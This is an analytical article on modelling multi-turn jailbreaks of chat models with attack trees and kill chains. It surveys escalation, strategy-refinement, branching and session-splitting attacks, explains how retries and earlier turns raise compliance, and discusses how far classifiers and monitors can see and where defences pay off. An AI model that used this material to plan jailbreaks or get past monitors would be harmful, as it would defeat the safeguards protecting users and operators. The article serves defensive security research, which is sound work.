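# Attack trees and multi-turn jailbreaks: which stages of a conversation should defences target?

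## Multi-turn jailbreaks, kill chains and how success is measured

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer messages. Developers also train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an attempt to make the model comply anyway. Many jailbreaks use a single cleverly worded message. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads the attempt over two or more messages and adapts each one to the conversation so far.

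Security engineers have long had models for attacks that take several steps. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root and branches for the steps it requires and the alternative routes to it. If each step is given a cost, an analyst can calculate the cheapest way to succeed. A kill chain is a simpler model, a fixed series of stages, any of which the defender may interrupt. Engineers use both to decide where to spend a limited defence budget. Conversations with a chat model also unfold in steps, so breaking an attack into steps might show a defender where in a conversation to act. A company can screen each incoming message, screen the answers, reread the whole conversation at every turn, or link conversations with one another. These options differ considerably in cost and in the burden they put on people who use the product for ordinary purposes.

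### What the model receives at each turn

At each turn of a chat, the software around the model puts together the conversation so far, usually with the operator's standing instructions at the top, and the model computes its next reply from all of that text. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, describes each reply as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the retained history. In a long chat, that history may not include everything that was said, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. Once a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to cut, summarise or look up the older parts.

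An attacker therefore writes part of the text that determines the model's next reply and influences much of the rest, because that text also includes the model's earlier answers. Whether the model cooperates or refuses at turn two, its answer becomes part of the input at turn three. So it matters whether an attacker retries (repeats the failed step from the same point in the conversation) or restarts (begins again with an empty history).

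The dependence on history also affects what a test can show. *Beyond Single-Turn* distinguishes static evaluation, where the transcript is fixed in advance, from interactive evaluation, where each message depends on the model's last reply. A defence that stops a set of recorded attack conversations has passed a static test, which doesn't show whether it would stop an attacker who notices the defence and changes tactics.

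### Refusal training and classifiers

Developers place safeguards both inside the model and around it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes how developers usually built the internal safeguards at the time. They trained a base model on a large amount of data, then fine-tuned it (trained it further, on a narrower signal) to remove harmful behaviour. OpenAI did this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. Anthropic's "constitutional AI" used feedback from an AI system instead.

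Refusal of this kind is a learned tendency. The information usually remains in the model, and the same 2024 paper notes that it is hard to reliably prevent a model from reproducing harmful output it has learned. Whether the model refuses depends on its input, which is the whole conversation, so an attacker has some room to make refusal less likely.

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that scores how likely a piece of text is to be prohibited. The operator can run it on the user's message, the model's reply, or both, and block anything that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent users. Because the classifier is separate from the model, the model's cooperative replies earlier in the chat do not necessarily sway it. But it can assess only the text the operator passes to it, so if it receives one message at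 a time, it cannot take earlier messages into account.

After a model is released, operators can also restrict particular users and limit how often they access it, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. These measures reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets but don't change the model's answers.

### The attack loop

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (security researchers use the initials for a "systematization of knowledge", a paper that puts a scattered literature in order), give a general procedure for multi-turn jailbreaks. Their literature search ran to August 2026. In its simplest form, with one conversation, the procedure needs little notation. Let T be the attacker's goal, N the largest number of turns allowed, and Hₜ the history after turn t. At each turn:

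1. The attacker settles on a plan σₜ, given the previous plan and the history Hₜ₋₁.
2. The attacker sends a message qₜ, which depends on T, σₜ and Hₜ₋₁.
3. The model returns a reply rₜ, which depends on qₜ and Hₜ₋₁.
4. The pair (qₜ, rₜ) joins the history, which becomes Hₜ.
5. A judge J compares the output obtained so far, Oₜ, with the goal and returns a score sₜ = J(Oₜ, T).

The attack succeeds at the first turn where sₜ reaches a preset threshold τ, and fails if sₜ doesn't reach τ by turn N. Oₜ is usually the latest reply, but it can also be something the attacker pieces together from several replies.

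The attacker uses both the goal T and the plan σₜ, and the judge has the goal, but neither is an input to step 3, where the model responds only to the text of the conversation. Step 3 is also random, so the model can refuse a message once and answer it the next time, even after the same history, which is partly why retries are worthwhile.

For attacks that run several conversations at once, Li and colleagues add a count Kₜ of the conversations active at turn t and a shared record that can carry information from one conversation to the others. The attack then sends the model at most K₁ + K₂ + … + K_N messages in total.

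### Four ways to organise an attack

The systematization sorts attacks by which part of this loop carries the harmful intent. The search found 60 records, of which 45 attack methods and 11 surveys, benchmarks and similar works remained after screening.

In a "dialogue-escalation" attack, the attacker starts with harmless requests and moves towards the prohibited one, so that the content of the earlier turns changes how the model interprets the later ones. Some build a pattern of agreement, while others supply a context in which the final request looks like a natural continuation.

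In "strategy-refinement" attacks, the attacker keeps the same goal and works on how to reach it, typically by revising the plan after a refusal. An algorithm may choose the next move from a numerical score of the last reply, or a second language model may read the refusal, work out what went wrong and rewrite the plan. Li and colleagues also put fixed schedules in this category because the attacker still explicitly plans the approach. This is a little odd, since an attacker who follows a fixed schedule doesn't refine anything during the attack.

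"Trajectory-branching" attacks explore several continuations of a conversation, drop the unpromising ones and use information from one branch to steer another. Tempest, one of the methods in the collection, searches breadth-first and carries signs of partial compliance from branch to branch. Sending several independent candidate messages does not qualify, because no information passes between them.

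In a "session-splitting" attack, the attacker divides a prohibited request into parts that look harmless, submits each part in a separate conversation and combines the answers elsewhere, so no single conversation contains the whole request. The term is narrower than the usual meaning of task splitting, because the taxonomy counts splitting within one conversation as a form of dialogue escalation.

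The labels overlap heavily. Of the 45 methods in the method table, 28 combine escalation with strategy refinement, eight use branching and only three split a goal between sessions. These numbers reflect what researchers have chosen to publish and are weak evidence of what attackers do. Sorting the methods also took judgement. Two reviewers independently agreed on 40 of the 45 and settled the other five by discussion.

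### How much a monitor can see

Li and colleagues distinguish the judge from the monitor, their term for whatever safety mechanism the deployed system can apply. The judge is used for measurement and is given the goal T. The monitor has to determine from the text whether there is a harmful goal at all, which is harder, so a good judge doesn't prove that a good monitor is available.

Monitors differ in observation scope, that is, in how much text they can take into account:

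- *One message*: the current message or reply, with at most its immediate context.
- *One whole conversation*: everything from the first message to the latest.
- *Several linked conversations*: different sessions, or different branches of one session, which the operator has connected with each other.

The systematization records the smallest scope that would expose the harmful intent of each attack method. By the same count of the table, six methods need only one message, 28 need the whole conversation and 11 need linked conversations. A monitor that looks at messages one at a time therefore lacks the context to recognize the harmful intent of 39 of the 45 methods.

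That figure is easy to over-read, because the scopes come from an analysis of how each method works. Li and colleagues did not run detectors at the three scopes and compare them. Exposing the intent is also a different task from recognising a harmful answer. In a plain escalation, the last reply may well contain the prohibited material in full, and a classifier that reads only that reply could block it without seeing the earlier turns. This is not possible with session-splitting, because the complete prohibited material exists only after the attacker has combined the pieces. The claim that one message is not enough is therefore much stronger for split tasks than for escalation.

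A monitor with a wider scope does not have to decide later. Li and colleagues point out that it can update its risk estimate with every new message and call for review once the evidence passes a threshold. They recommend that evaluations report the earliest point at which the harmful goal becomes identifiable. Defenders need this information to choose where to act, but the usual measure of success does not include it.

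### Judges, budgets and the attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test goals for which a judge (a person or another model) rules that the model gave the prohibited output. In their own experiments, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to score each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. They counted a goal as achieved if any reply within the turn budget scored 4 or more.

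Because that definition requires only "at least one" successful reply, a judge's false positives accumulate over a conversation. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless reply in a hundred as a success, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in ten harmless replies is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Longer conversations can thus look more dangerous partly because they give the judge more chances to be wrong. The evidence for model judges in general is decent but comes from a different task. *Beyond Single-Turn* cites a finding from MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark of two-turn dialogues, that strong models agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time. Those evaluators were comparing the quality of answers, not deciding whether an answer gave real help with something prohibited.

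The budget has a similar effect on the true successes. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker would succeed at least once about 40% of the time with ten attempts and about 92% of the time with fifty (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). Real turns are not independent, since each depends on the history, but more attempts still raise the chance of success for any attacker who can keep trying, so a success rate reported without a budget is close to meaningless.

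The turn budget N limits the length of a conversation, while the query budget limits the total number of messages to the target model. An attack with five branches of ten turns each needs a turn budget of 10 but a query budget of 50. Neither budget includes the messages that an automated attacker exchanges with its own helper model. Two methods reported as using "ten turns" may therefore send very different numbers of messages in total.

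Sample size also limits how precise the measured rates are. The experiments in the systematization used 50, 100 or 400 harmful goals, depending on the method under test. With 50 goals, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way, so a gap of a few points between two defences would be almost no evidence that one is better.

### The kill chain

The best-known model of an attack in stages comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, were concerned with well-resourced groups that break into networks over months or years to steal information. They borrowed the idea from US military targeting doctrine, which describes an operation as a sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and calls it a chain because any one deficiency interrupts the whole. The authors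 turned this round and described the intruder's operation as the chain. Their seven stages are these, each with one of the countermeasures they list:

| Stage | What the intruder does | A countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Web analytics, to notice the research |
| Weaponization | Packs malicious code into a deliverable file | Network intrusion detection |
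| Delivery | Gets the file to the target, for example by email | Filtering at a proxy server |
| Exploitation | Triggers the code, often through a software flaw | Patching the flaw |
| Installation | Installs a backdoor for lasting access | Antivirus software |
| Command and control | Opens a channel to steer the compromised machine | Firewall rules |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data | Audit logs |

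The intruder has to get through all seven stages in order, so Hutchins and colleagues conclude that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". They also dispute the conventional view that attackers have an inherent advantage.

Hutchins and colleagues also want detection to move to earlier stages. A defender who first notices an intruder at stage six knows that the previous five have already succeeded. Conventional incident response starts after exploitation, when damage may be under way and fewer clues are available. An intruder who switches to a different backdoor can then evade defences that look only for the old one. Hutchins and colleagues tell defenders to study even the attempts they block early and reconstruct what would have followed, because the next attempt may deliver the same tools by a different route. They favour measures at every stage, in case one fails.

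Hutchins and colleagues' main evidence is a case from March 2009. Lockheed Martin's response team caught two malicious emails on successive days, both carrying a PDF file that exploited a known flaw. A third arrived nearly three weeks later, with a new sender, a new subject and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw the defenders did not know about. The team still stopped it, because the intruders had reused an internet address from the second email and the backdoor and control server from both earlier attempts. The case is a good illustration, but it is a single campaign, described by the company that defended against it, and the defence depended on the intruders' reuse of old parts. Hutchins and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that intruders have to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their operations economical, which benefits the defender.

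Critics object that the kill chain's earliest stages mostly take place outside the defended network, where the defender can observe little, and that real attackers do not keep to its sequence. Both objections matter for conversations. Microsoft's introduction to the kill chain says that attackers don't always follow every stage, and that the security industry has developed other models in response. One of these is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of observed attacker behaviour whose stages are similar to those of the kill chain but have no fixed order. As of 2023, it listed over 300 techniques under 14 tactical aims, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*.

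The second objection is to the model's logic, because breaking one link stops an attack only if the attacker needs that link. If an intruder can skip a stage or reach the same point another way, even a perfect defence at that stage may only change the attacker's route. Drawing the stages in a row does not show that each one is necessary to the attack.

A jailbreak conversation raises both problems. The attacker plans out of sight, as in reconnaissance, and can respond to a refusal by rewording, branching or starting again. Escalation also makes early detection harder, because the opening messages are harmless. Blocking them would also block the students and novelists who ask the same things, but waiting for clearer evidence gives up the advantage that Hutchins and colleagues wanted from acting early.

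## How an attack tree is calculated, and what it predicts for a conversation

Unlike the kill chain, an attack tree requires the analyst to decide which steps the attacker could do without. Under each goal, the analyst lists the sub-goals and marks whether the attacker needs all of them (an AND node) or only one (an OR node). Those marks largely determine how useful a defence at any given point is.

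Engineers already had a similar diagram, the fault tree, for working out how failures in a machine combine into an accident. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the first version for security to Weiss, who in 1991 published "threat logic trees" and a procedure for calculating the value of a whole tree from the values of its smallest parts. Weiss's example goal was getting administrator privileges on a Unix computer. The name "attack tree" dates from a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues, though people usually credit Bruce Schneier, a security engineer who popularised the method in a magazine article a year later.

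### Schneier's safe

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives the example of an attacker whose goal is to open a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange a faulty installation that makes the safe easy to open later. Any of the four is enough, so the root is an OR node. To learn the combination, the attacker can find it written down or get it from the owner, for instance by bribery or eavesdropping. Eavesdropping is an AND node, because the attacker has to both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. The leaves are the nodes that the analyst doesn't break down further.

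In the simplest calculation, the analyst labels each leaf possible or impossible and works up the tree. An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node only if all of them are. In Schneier's example of a safe, the only possible attacks are cutting it open and bribing the owner. The same procedure works for any yes-or-no property, such as whether an attack is legal or requires special equipment.

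It also works for costs. If the children of a node cost c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, then:

- an OR node costs min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ), because the attacker takes the cheapest alternative;
- an AND node costs c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, because the attacker has to pay for every step.

The value at the root is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. If the safe holds $100,000, its owner can reasonably ignore any attack that costs more. The analyst can also drop branches that a particular kind of attacker wouldn't use. Schneier's bored graduate students probably won't bribe anyone, but organised criminals may well do so and risk prison.

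To test a countermeasure, the analyst changes the leaf it affects and recalculates. In the article, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Suppose the owner pays that person more, which raises the cost of a successful bribe by $60,000, to $80,000. The cost at the root rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, because threatening the person is now the cheapest attack (Schneier presumes that the money goes on hiring thugs).

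Schneier's second example, the email encryption program PGP, illustrates the same point. In 1999, people who worried about PGP's security mostly worried about the length of its encryption keys. In the tree, breaking the encryption is one of the more expensive ways to read someone's mail. Recording the victim's keystrokes or tampering with the program on their hard drive is much easier, so a longer key doesn't change the value at the root.

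All of this depends on the analyst having thought of every attack, and Schneier concedes that there is always a chance of forgetting one. Adding an alternative under an OR node can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a tree with missing routes makes the system look safer than it is, or at best gets the right answer by luck. Shostack's handbook for software engineers, *Threat Modeling* (2014), recommends checking each node of the finished tree for other ways it could happen.

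Shostack also shows how easily readers mistake an AND for an OR. An outline of attacks on voting equipment lists "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access" one under the other, without indicating that the attacker needs both, in that order. Shostack expects most trees to consist only of alternatives and advises people to draw them that way. That advice is less useful for a conversation, where the main question is which turns the attacker needs. A published list of "stages" in a jailbreak is as ambiguous as the voting outline.

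### A conversation with invented costs

A small attack tree for a chat model shows the arithmetic. The attacker's goal is to get one piece of prohibited output, and there are three routes to it. The numbers below are invented units of attacker effort and describe no real model.

- *Repeated direct requests* cost 40.
- *Escalation* is an ordered AND of three steps that cost 2, 5 and 8, so it costs 15. The first step is a harmless opening, the second moves closer to the subject, and the third is the prohibited request.
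- *Task splitting* is an AND of three harmless-looking requests that cost 6, 6 and 10, so it costs 22. Combining the answers costs nothing here.

Splitting is an AND node because no single answer is enough. *TwinGate* (2026) proposes a defence against attacks in which harm arises only when the answers are combined.

The root costs min(40, 15, 22) = 15. A defender can now try out some changes:

| Change | Direct | Escalation | Splitting | Root |
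|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 15 | 22 | 15 |
| Add 20 to the last step of escalation | 40 | 35 | 22 | 22 |
| Add 20 to the first step of escalation | 40 | 35 | 22 | 22 |
| Add 15 to escalation and 15 to splitting | 40 | 30 | 37 | 30 |
| Add 20 to a step that all three routes share | 60 | 35 | 42 | 35 |

When the defender adds 20 to the last step of escalation, that route's total more than doubles, but the root rises by only 7 because the attacker switches to splitting. The other 13 units are wasted. If the defender instead adds 15 to both routes, the root rises to 30. As long as direct requests still work at a value of 40, stronger defences against escalation and splitting cannot raise the root above 40.

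### What the diagram stands for

Schneier described the method informally, which left some questions open, such as when two differently drawn trees describe the same set of attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk answered this in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005) by defining what a tree means. They define an attack as a collection of steps, which may include repeats, and a tree as the set of attacks that reach its root. The intermediate nodes only organise the drawing.

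Mauw and Oostdijk use the example of getting a free lunch. One way is to order a meal and leave without paying, either through the bathroom window or by running. This part of the tree represents two attacks, {order, window} and {order, run}. If ordering costs x, leaving through the window costs y and running costs z, the cost of the cheapest attack is the same whether one works up the tree or lists the attacks and compares them, because x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z). Mauw and Oostdijk prove that working up the tree gives consistent answers for any measure whose two rules, here addition and taking the minimum, combine in this way.

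The defender's cost does not have this property. Stopping one attack only requires blocking the step that is cheapest to block. Suppose we add these costs to cover several attacks, and that the restaurant can prevent ordering for 3, bar the window for 2 and stop runners for 2 (the numbers are again invented). Working up the tree as drawn gives min(3, 2 + 2) = 3, but working from the list of the same attacks gives min(3, 2) + min(3, 2) = 4. The correct answer is 3, because blocking the order once stops both attacks, while the list counts each attack as though it needed its own defence. So a defender can't run the attacker's calculation in reverse, and has to find the cheapest set of steps to block that includes at least one from every attack.

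Shared steps complicate the attacker's side too. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives the example of a pickpocket who can succeed by skill or by luck but has to walk next to the victim either way. That step has two parents, so the diagram is no longer strictly a tree. If two children of an AND node rely on the same step, Schneier's rule counts it twice, although the attacker performs it once. The paper proves that finding the smallest successful attack in such diagrams is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that is efficient in every case. This hardly matters for a conversation whose diagram has a dozen leaves, because a computer can check every combination.

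### Steps that have to come in order

Mauw and Oostdijk's definition of an attack ignores order, so an escalation and the same messages sent in reverse order count as the same attack. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) adds an ordered AND node, which the attacker achieves only by reaching its sub-goals in a fixed sequence.

Whether the order of steps affects the result depends on the quantity being calculated. Jhawar and colleagues calculate the minimum time for an attack on a file server. One route has three steps that must happen in order and take 3, 5 and 7 units, or 15 in total. The other has two steps that take 8 and 9 units and can run at the same time, so it takes 9. The fastest attack therefore takes min(15, 9) = 9 units. For time, an ordered AND is the sum of its steps and a plain AND is the maximum. For money or effort, both kinds of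 AND are sums, so the order makes no difference.

If the invented numbers for the chat model were minutes, escalation would still take 15, because each message has to wait for the previous reply. An attacker who split a task into three parts and sent them in parallel would finish in 10. Escalation would be the cheapest route and splitting the fastest, so a defender would have to know whether the attacker cares about cost or speed.

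### Putting the defender in the tree

A plain attack tree represents defences only as changes to its numbers. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) gives defences their own nodes. A defence can sit at any level, counter the attack above it and be countered by an attack below it. In the paper's example of a data centre, attackers guess passwords from a dictionary, and the company responds by requiring complicated ones. Employees then write these on sticky notes or reuse them elsewhere, which gives the attacker two new ways in. A security guard protects the building but also carries keys to every room, and an intruder can bribe or overpower the guard. Recalculating the leaves of the original tree would not reveal the routes that these defences create.

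According to *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025), earlier research on these trees assigned numbers only to the attacker's actions. The paper also assigns costs to the defender's actions and calculates the highest cost that each defence budget lets the defender impose on the attacker.

Returns on defence fall as more routes tie for the lowest cost. In the tree for the chat model, if each unit of defence spending adds one unit to the cost of one route, spending the first 7 units on escalation raises the root from 15 to 22. Escalation and splitting then cost the attacker the same, so the defender has to raise both, and each further point on the root takes 2 units. Another 36 units raise the root to 40, where direct requests tie with the other two routes and each further point takes 3 units. A measure at a step that all three routes share would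 have raised the root by one point per unit throughout.

### Exploitability scores for a hospital assistant

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) is the most direct application of attack trees to language models so far. It analyses a medical assistant in which a language model reads patient records and calls outside tools, and draws attack-defence trees for three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and cutting off access to those records.

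Nagaraja and Bahsi replace costs with the exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The score is 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI. The factors reflect how close the attacker has to get to the system (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a legitimate user has to do something (UI). A higher score means an easier attack, and the easiest leaves in the study score 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi take each leaf's score from a similar published flaw, or reason by analogy where they find none.

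An OR node takes the highest score among its children, and an AND node, ordered or not, takes the lowest. An attack is therefore as easy as its hardest step, whereas under Schneier's sum every additional step makes the attack harder.

Their main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. The attacker first needs access to the channel that carries prompts, by any of five means, and then has to deliver a malicious prompt. The path is an ordered AND of access and delivery, and these are its scores under different defences:

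| Defences | Access | Delivery | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Harden the easiest means of access | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Harden all five means of access | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Harden delivery only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Harden all access and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

The easiest means of access is to take over a user's computer. Tying sessions to particular devices cuts its score from 3.89 to 1.62, but the overall access score falls only to 2.84, because hijacking an account or being a malicious user already scored that much. The bribe in Schneier's example has the same effect. Modestly hardening the delivery step lowers the path's score more, because all five means of access lead to that step. Adding human approval to full access hardening doesn't lower the score further, though Nagaraja and Bahsi still see some value in it as a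 last resort for high-stakes clinical actions.

These scores are calculated, and nobody attacked a system to check them. Nagaraja and Bahsi score 15 branches, and 13 have the same overall severity of 7.5, so the method barely ranks attacks. They put more weight on how a score changes when they add a defence. Their rule for the complexity of delivery is also hard to justify. They set it by majority vote among the five means of access, so the delivery score in the third row falls even though no defence was added to delivery. A real attacker uses one means of access and has no reason to be affected by the other four.

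The bigger limitation here is that Nagaraja and Bahsi's tree divides delivery into kinds of injection but not into conversation turns. On a public chatbot the attacker is a user, so gaining access takes almost no effort and almost all the difficulty is in delivery. Working out where in a conversation to defend requires extending the tree downwards, as the invented example does.

### Search trees in automated red-teaming

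Another kind of tree, the search tree, is common in work on jailbreaks. It records what automated red-teaming programs such as Tempest try when they attack a system to find its weaknesses. These programs explore several continuations of a conversation at once. The tree's root is the start of the conversation, each branch is a message the program tried, and each node is the state of the conversation after the model's reply.

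An attack tree has the goal at the root. Its branches are sub-goals, each of which an attacker may be able to achieve with many different messages. For example, "Build up a plausible context" could be one node in an attack tree, while a search tree might contain 50 attempts at it. Mauw and Oostdijk make much the same distinction between attack trees and attack graphs, which describe sequences of events.

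Confusing a search tree with an attack tree leads to bad inferences about defence. The branches of a search tree are alternatives, so if the model refuses at one, the attacker loses that attempt and can try another. Many dead branches may only mean that the program had a large budget. Blocking a sub-goal in an attack tree is a much stronger result, because it defeats every message that could have achieved that sub-goal, including untried ones. To show that a defence has done this, a researcher would need to see many varied attempts at the same sub-goal fail. A search tree also doesn't show which turns are necessary, because a successful path includes every message the program sent along the way, useful or not.

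### Five predictions

If attack trees are a good model of multi-turn jailbreaks, the following should hold.

1. Defending a shared step does most. In the invented tree, 20 units at a step common to all routes raise the root to 35, while the same 20 on escalation alone raise it to 22. The difficulty is finding such a step. A check on replies covers direct requests and escalation but not splitting. If the check added 20 to the first two routes, the root would rise only to 22, exactly as if the defender had dealt with escalation alone. What all three have in common is access to the model, which points towards controls on accounts.

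2. Hardening one route sends the attacker to the next cheapest. A defence against escalation should reduce the success of escalation by more than it reduces the success of attackers who are free to choose. Researchers can observe this only if they let the attacker switch methods. If they replay recorded escalations against the defended model, they will measure the first effect and miss the second.

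3. Removing a necessary step makes the attack fail. If escalation needs all three of its steps, then deleting any one of them from a successful conversation should ruin it. There is a complication here, because in a tree without ordered nodes extra steps never spoil an attack. As Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note, a successful attack stays successful when the attacker adds to it. A real conversation may therefore contain idle turns, and removing one of those should change nothing. The prediction applies to a minimal attack, one from which nothing can be cut. If no single turn in a conversation turned out to matter, one would have to conclude that the turns can stand in for each other, or that the attack was never an AND of turns to begin with.

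4. Order matters where the AND is ordered. Shuffling the messages of an escalation should make it fail. Shuffling the parts of a split task should make no difference, provided that no part builds on the answer to another. This is a fairly sharp test, since the shuffled conversation contains the same messages as the original and differs only in their sequence.

5. AND logic alone favours neither early nor late steps. Adding 20 to the first step of escalation has the same effect as adding 20 to the last, and so does making either of them impossible. The choice between them has to rest on how well the defender can detect each step and what it costs to act there.

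### Early and late steps

The attack tree and the kill chain differ on the fifth prediction. Hutchins and colleagues preferred early detection, partly to limit the damage, but nothing in the AND itself supports that preference, so it has to be added separately. *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs* (2019) adds it explicitly. Its algorithm selects defences for a computer network. As the budget grows, it takes into account a step's position as well as risk and cost, to block the attack as early as possible.

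In a conversation, however, attacks are often easier to distinguish from innocent use at a later stage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of a million conversations are escalations, and that their opening message also appears in 20,000 innocent conversations and their final request in 50. Refusing the opening message would stop all 100 attacks but turn away 200 innocent users for each one. Refusing the final request would stop the same attacks and turn away one innocent user for every two. The two policies are identical in the tree because both make escalation impossible and raise the root to 22. Likewise, refusing to take orders was the cheapest way to stop people leaving the restaurant without paying only if we ignore the honest customers who would also be turned away.

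Task splitting also changes the argument about damage. In an escalation, the early answers are harmless and of little use to the attacker, so a late block loses almost nothing as long as it comes before the prohibited reply goes out. In task splitting, the attacker keeps every answer. If the third part is blocked, they still have the first two and can look for the third elsewhere, perhaps from another company's model. Early action would be more useful against task splitting, but it is also harder. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) argues that a safeguard that checks only the current request cannot distinguish a step of such an attack from ordinary use, and that a better classifier for single requests would not fix this.

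The tree has no natural place for any of this, because its numbers describe the attacker's effort. Nagaraja and Bahsi face the same limit. They leave exploitability unchanged for logging, alerts and audits, reasoning that these don't make a single successful attack any harder, and treat the benefits separately.

Their weakest-link rule does bring back a mild preference among steps. Suppose escalation costs only as much as its hardest step, which is 8, instead of the sum of its steps. To raise that to 10, the defender could add 2 to the last step, 5 to the middle one or 8 to the first. The smallest addition is to the step that is already hardest, wherever it comes in the sequence. In an escalation that is probably the final request, since that is the one the developers trained the model to refuse. Under Schneier's sum, adding 2 to any step raises the total by 2, so no step is preferable. Which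 rule suits a conversation better depends on whether an attacker's effort accumulates from turn to turn, which the tree does not show.

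## Where a language model violates the assumptions of an attack tree

Calculations on an attack tree assume that an expert can put a number on each leaf, that steps succeed or fail independently, that completing a step never hurts the attacker, that the attacker either reaches a goal or doesn't, and that the analyst can list all the leaves. Researchers have mostly stated these assumptions openly. They are tolerable approximations for a physical safe, but a chat model violates all five. Only some of these violations change the advice about where to defend.

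### Sampled answers

*Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees* (Buldas, Laud and colleagues, 2006) added probabilities to Schneier's costs. Experts estimate each leaf's chance of success, along with the attacker's costs and expected penalties. An AND node's chance of success is the product of its children's chances. The attacker gets one try at each leaf.

A chat model samples its answers, so an attacker who fails can try again. If n independent tries each succeed with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, ten tries give about 65%. An expert's estimate of 10% for a leaf of the attack tree could therefore be right for a single try but far too low for an attacker who keeps trying.

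In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repeating harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023. The model complied with none of 50 requests when asked each one once. They then sent each request 100 times with the same wording, at the software's default level of randomness, and a model acting as judge found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. Some of these may be false positives, which accumulate over 100 answers as they do over a long conversation.

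The formula overestimates the attacker's success if p differs between requests and we use its average. Suppose half of the requests succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 10%, but after ten tries the attacker has succeeded on only 45% of the requests, not the 65% that the formula predicts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In their model, the share of requests that still resist after N tries eventually shrinks like N^−α, where a small α means that many requests are nearly immune. From 100 tries per request, they predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

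The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, one attack had a lower success rate than another on a single try but a higher one by the fifteenth. A defender therefore can't even tell which of two attacks is easier from a single number per leaf, unless the number of tries is also given.

Some evaluations instead measure how reliably an attack works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a success only if all k tries succeed. With five tries, an attack that works half the time has a 3% chance of succeeding every time and a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Most attackers need only one good answer, so the 97% figure is the relevant one for defence.

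### Earlier answers change the odds

Multiplying each step's separate probability at an AND node is correct only if the steps are independent. In general, the chance of completing three steps is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both. A chat model's input includes the earlier exchanges, so the difference between this figure and the simple product can be large.

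Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured how an earlier exchange changes the response to an identical request. In the "door-in-the-face" technique, which comes from social psychology, a person asks for too much, is refused, and then asks for what they wanted. Jordan used 60 requests for a negative opinion about some class of real institutions, along with an exaggerated version of each, designed to be refused. Jordan gave nine commercial models the smaller request either on its own or after the exaggerated one.

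Anthropic's Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after the exaggerated request. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Leaf values measured in fresh conversations would be similar for the two models, but they would underestimate Opus 5's compliance at the second turn and overestimate Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

The technique did not work as a jailbreak when Jordan tried it on requests from public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused, most of which asked for something usable such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5 became less so. But any large effect of one exchange on the next, whether it raises or lowers compliance, makes the tree's product of separately measured probabilities unreliable.

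### Steps that backfire

In a tree without ordered nodes, completing a step may not help the attacker but can never hurt them, a property that *How hard can it be?* (2024) calls coherence. A failed step wastes whatever the attacker put into it but has no other effect.

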